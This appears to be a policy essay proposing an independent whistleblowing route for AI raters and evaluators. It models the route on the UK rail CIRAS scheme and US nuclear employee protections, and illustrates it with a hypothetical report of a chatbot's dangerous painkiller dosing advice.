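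Anyone who works for a CIRAS member can report, including about a company other than their employer. In *Supplying peace of mind*, CIRAS's director, Catherine Baker, gives the example of someone who saw staff on a site misusing machinery and ignoring speed restrictions. The company investigated, sent its findings back through CIRAS, and reminded its own employees to check contractors' training.

Reports to CIRAS are confidential but not anonymous. An analyst takes the reporter's name so the two can stay in contact, then withholds it from the company. CIRAS says only its three-person reporting team knows who reporters are. Analysts leave out job titles and mention a location only if enough people work there to hide the reporter. CIRAS says they suggest another channel if a problem is tied too closely to one person. It deletes the reporter's personal details six months after a case closes.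 Because of these precautions, companies sometimes receive too little detail to investigate fully, according to the CIRAS handbook.

The company investigates itself and writes a reply, which CIRAS passes on. If the reporter is still worried, CIRAS carries messages between the two. In 2016 the process took two to three months. CIRAS cannot make a company change anything, and the quality of replies varies. In RailStaff's *Expert commentary* (2026), Catherine Baker says some companies treat reports as a chance to learn, while others check that they followed their procedures and conclude that everything is fine. According to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Mather, 2025, *Railways*), the rail regulator runs a separate anonymous whistleblowing service, which would suit a worker who wants enforcement.

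According to CIRAS, 73% of reports in the year to March 2024 led to some action, and 69% of reporters had tried internal channels first. CIRAS judged that 39% of the concerns could have caused a major accident. These are its own figures, and the percentages do not show how many people use the service. In a CIRAS survey in late 2025, members asked for an annual summary of reports.

Contractors may be using CIRAS less than they could. Most members are supply-chain companies, but many of the reports come from train operators and the companies that manage the track. Reports to CIRAS about companies other than the reporter's employer, the kind a rater would usually need to make, also fell in 2023/24.

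### Nuclear contractors in the United States

A contractor's employee at an American nuclear plant can report directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has power over the whole site. The federal regulation *Employee protection* (10 CFR 50.7, 2011) bars the plant's licence holder, its contractors and their subcontractors from punishing employees for telling the NRC or their own employer about a possible violation. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order reinstatement and back pay.

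If a subcontractor breaks this rule, the NRC can fine the subcontractor or the plant's operator, and can revoke the operator's licence. Operators therefore have a strong reason to care how their suppliers treat people who report, but AI developers have no operating licence that a regulator could revoke.

The rule also bans any employment agreement that would prohibit, restrict or "otherwise discourage" such reports. Operators must post a notice where workers will see it on the way to or from work. For AI raters who work at home, the notice could go on the task page, which they open every day. A parallel rule for nuclear materials, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection*, had the same wording on contractors and subcontractors in July 2026.

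The protection covers employees, so a freelancer might not qualify, and a report has to concern nuclear law, though that law is very detailed.

The NRC received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. For the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, its table *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* lists 28 in 2022, when construction was nearing its end, and 5 in 2023. Construction sites use many contractors, but the table counts them together with the operator's employees and anonymous reporters, so it doesn't show how many of the 28 allegations came from contractors.

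### Thirty whistleblowers, 1978 to 2020

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what motivated past whistleblowers to report and what deterred them. They drew 30 cases, covering 15 industries, at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work, and gave ranges where the sources were unclear.

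Of the 30 whistleblowers, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Half made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it. Four (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them lost it. Money was a factor in 27% of cases, though few of the whistleblowers had used a procedure that could have paid them.

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, at least as large as the 10–30% that American financial regulators pay. They also want people to be able to report anonymously, online or through a lawyer, and to get advice if they are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

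The researchers acknowledge that their sample is small, mostly American and full of famous people, who are less likely to have been anonymous. They also note that it leaves out everyone who failed or kept quiet.

A more basic difference is that a rater may have seen only one answer, while at least 90% of the whistleblowers in the sample understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. At least 90% were also insiders, mostly executives or mid-level staff. "Insider" here includes some contractors' staff, such as Reality Winner, who leaked an intelligence report to The Intercept while working for a supplier to the National Security Agency. Investigators found her partly because logs showed that only six people had printed the document, and an item number in a rater's report could narrow the search to one person.

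Rewards would do little for most raters, because there is no penalty to share if the painkiller advice breaks no law. Beri and Baker also suggest that people who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, might not need the full reward, and a developer could say the same of red-teamers. The proposed advice service would suit raters much better, because someone who isn't sure whether a dose is dangerous, and whose manager discourages questions to colleagues, needs somebody to ask.

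### The parts of a route for AI

A scheme for AI could borrow the railway's coverage and the nuclear industry's access to a regulator. It would need seven parts.

1. Anyone who sees a model, its outputs or its guidelines through work may report, whatever their contract and wherever they live. Australia's rail scheme, described in ATSB's *REPCON*, already accepts reports from any person and mentions contractors by name.
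2. A notice on every task page explains the route in the rater's language. It includes a project code that the intake body can match to the client, so the rater doesn't need to know whose model it is. The address keeps working after the project ends.
3. The intake body is independent of the platform and the developer. Both pay for it through a levy based on turnover, and neither can choose its staff or close its cases. Raters help to oversee it.
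4. People may send it confidential material. A law like the nuclear rule would be the safest basis. Until there is one, developers can promise not to sue and require the same promise from their suppliers.
5. Analysts compare reports from all the suppliers before rejecting any as too thin.
6. The reporter gets an acknowledgement within two working days. If a public model may be endangering someone's life, the developer has a week to say what it will do. For other reports it has three months, the limit in the EU directive.
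7. If the developer misses a deadline or gives a poor answer, the intake body sends the case to a public authority. The reporter can also go there directly at any time.

The sixth part goes further than CIRAS, which refuses urgent, real-time problems because it cannot guarantee an answer in time. That is reasonable on the railway, where a worker who finds a loose rail can phone the signaller. A rater who sees a chatbot give dangerous advice has no equivalent contact, and the chatbot may repeat the advice that evening.

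The seventh is the hardest to arrange in the United States. In Europe, cases could go to the AI Office. An American case might go to a state attorney general, who could act only if the developer had broken a law. A report about a dangerous but legal answer could therefore pass through every stage without reaching anyone able to order a fix.

Somebody also has to make developers join. Developers can require their suppliers to join by contract, as Network Rail does, but no private company has the power to require the same of developers. A government could make membership a condition of buying their models. That would need no new regulator, though a developer that could do without government contracts might stay out.

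### What Psst and AIWI already provide

Two non-profits supply some of these parts. Psst, which supports whistleblowers in technology companies and government, provides independent intake and a form of pooling through an encrypted online safe. People who deposit information can ask for legal help straight away or leave the material there until someone else deposits something similar.

AIWI, the charity that reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, has a service called Third Opinion that lets AI insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without handing over confidential material. A rater could ask whether a certain dose is dangerous without saying which model recommended it. This is close to the advice service Beri and Baker want.

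Neither organisation can put a notice on a task page, release a rater from a contract or make a developer reply. American trade secret law may protect someone who gives Psst's lawyers evidence of suspected lawbreaking, but that protection doesn't cover the painkiller advice. Matching is also difficult when depositors don't know whose model they are describing. Two raters on different platforms could report the same fault under two project names, and only someone who can link both names to one client would know that the reports are related.

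### One rater's report

Suppose all seven parts exist. The freelance rater sees the painkiller advice on a Monday. She writes down the item number and the project code, finishes her session, and sends a message from her own phone saying that the dose looks far too high. She gives her name because she wants a reply.

On Tuesday an analyst acknowledges the report and asks her what the user's question was and whether she has told anyone else. The project code leads to a developer whose chatbot is already on sale. Three earlier reports about painkillers, from raters on two other platforms, lead to the same chatbot. A pharmacist confirms that the dose could damage someone's liver.

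The intake body asks the public chatbot the question 200 times and gets a dangerous answer 9 times. It can now leave out her item number, because the developer can reproduce the fault from the question alone. If the model were unreleased, the analyst would ask the developer for several hundred items from the same project, including hers. CIRAS takes the same precaution with small workplaces.

On Wednesday the developer's safety team receives the question, the nine answers and the pharmacist's note, without the name of any rater or platform. It changes the model's safeguards by the following Monday. Even if another 200 attempts produced no bad answer, the fault could still appear in up to about 1.5% of answers, so the intake body asks the question 2,000 times. None of the answers gives a dangerous dose, which suggests that the rate is now below about 0.15%.

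On Tuesday, eight days after her first message, she hears what the developer changed and how the intake body checked the change. She also learns that three other people had reported the problem. If the developer had ignored the report, the intake body would have sent it to an authority the next day and told her so.

Six weeks later her tasks stop. The platform has to give a reason, as a rail sponsor would, and its membership terms allow the intake body to inspect the project's records. The project may have ended for everyone. If it hasn't, the intake body can confirm the date of her report, provided she agrees to be named. It should therefore keep her details for longer than CIRAS does, until the deadline for any legal claim has passed.

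### Leaks, false reports, cost and hazardous details

Developers would probably worry most about leaks. One office would know about faults in every company's models, which would make it worth hacking, and an analyst could later join a competitor. The best protection is to collect very little. A rater's report would usually need only an item number and a sentence. An evaluator's report might contain secrets, so it may be better to send it straight to an authority equipped to protect them. CIRAS says it has kept every reporter's identity confidential since 1996, but few people would have much reason to steal its reports, which cover problems such as slippery stairs.

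An AI reporting scheme will receive false and trivial reports. Beri and Baker cite figures showing that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. They argue that false tips do little damage to compliance if few of them succeed. Analysts can settle many reports about a chatbot's answers by asking it the same question again, but not reports about a troubling instruction or a hidden purpose. Some reports may also be malicious, perhaps sent by a competitor. Analysts who know each reporter's name are more likely to spot these than the operators of an anonymous form.

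The cost of such a scheme looks modest relative to the industry's revenue. If ten platforms had 30,000 raters each, and 1% of the raters reported something every quarter, the scheme would receive 12,000 reports a year. At three hours per report, it would need about 21 full-time analysts, who might cost $3.2 million a year at $150,000 each, well under 1% of Mercor's revenue alone. Medical and technical experts would add to the cost, and developers would have to pay their own staff to investigate, though a careful developer ought to be doing much of that work anyway.

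Hazardous details need stricter handling than the rest of a report. The form should tell people to give the item number instead of pasting in instructions for a weapon. A red-teamer who has to explain how to get past a safeguard should be able to speak to a specialist with the right clearance. Pooling reports adds another risk, because several reports that each reveal one harmless-looking step could together describe a working method. Only a few analysts should be able to see those reports side by side.
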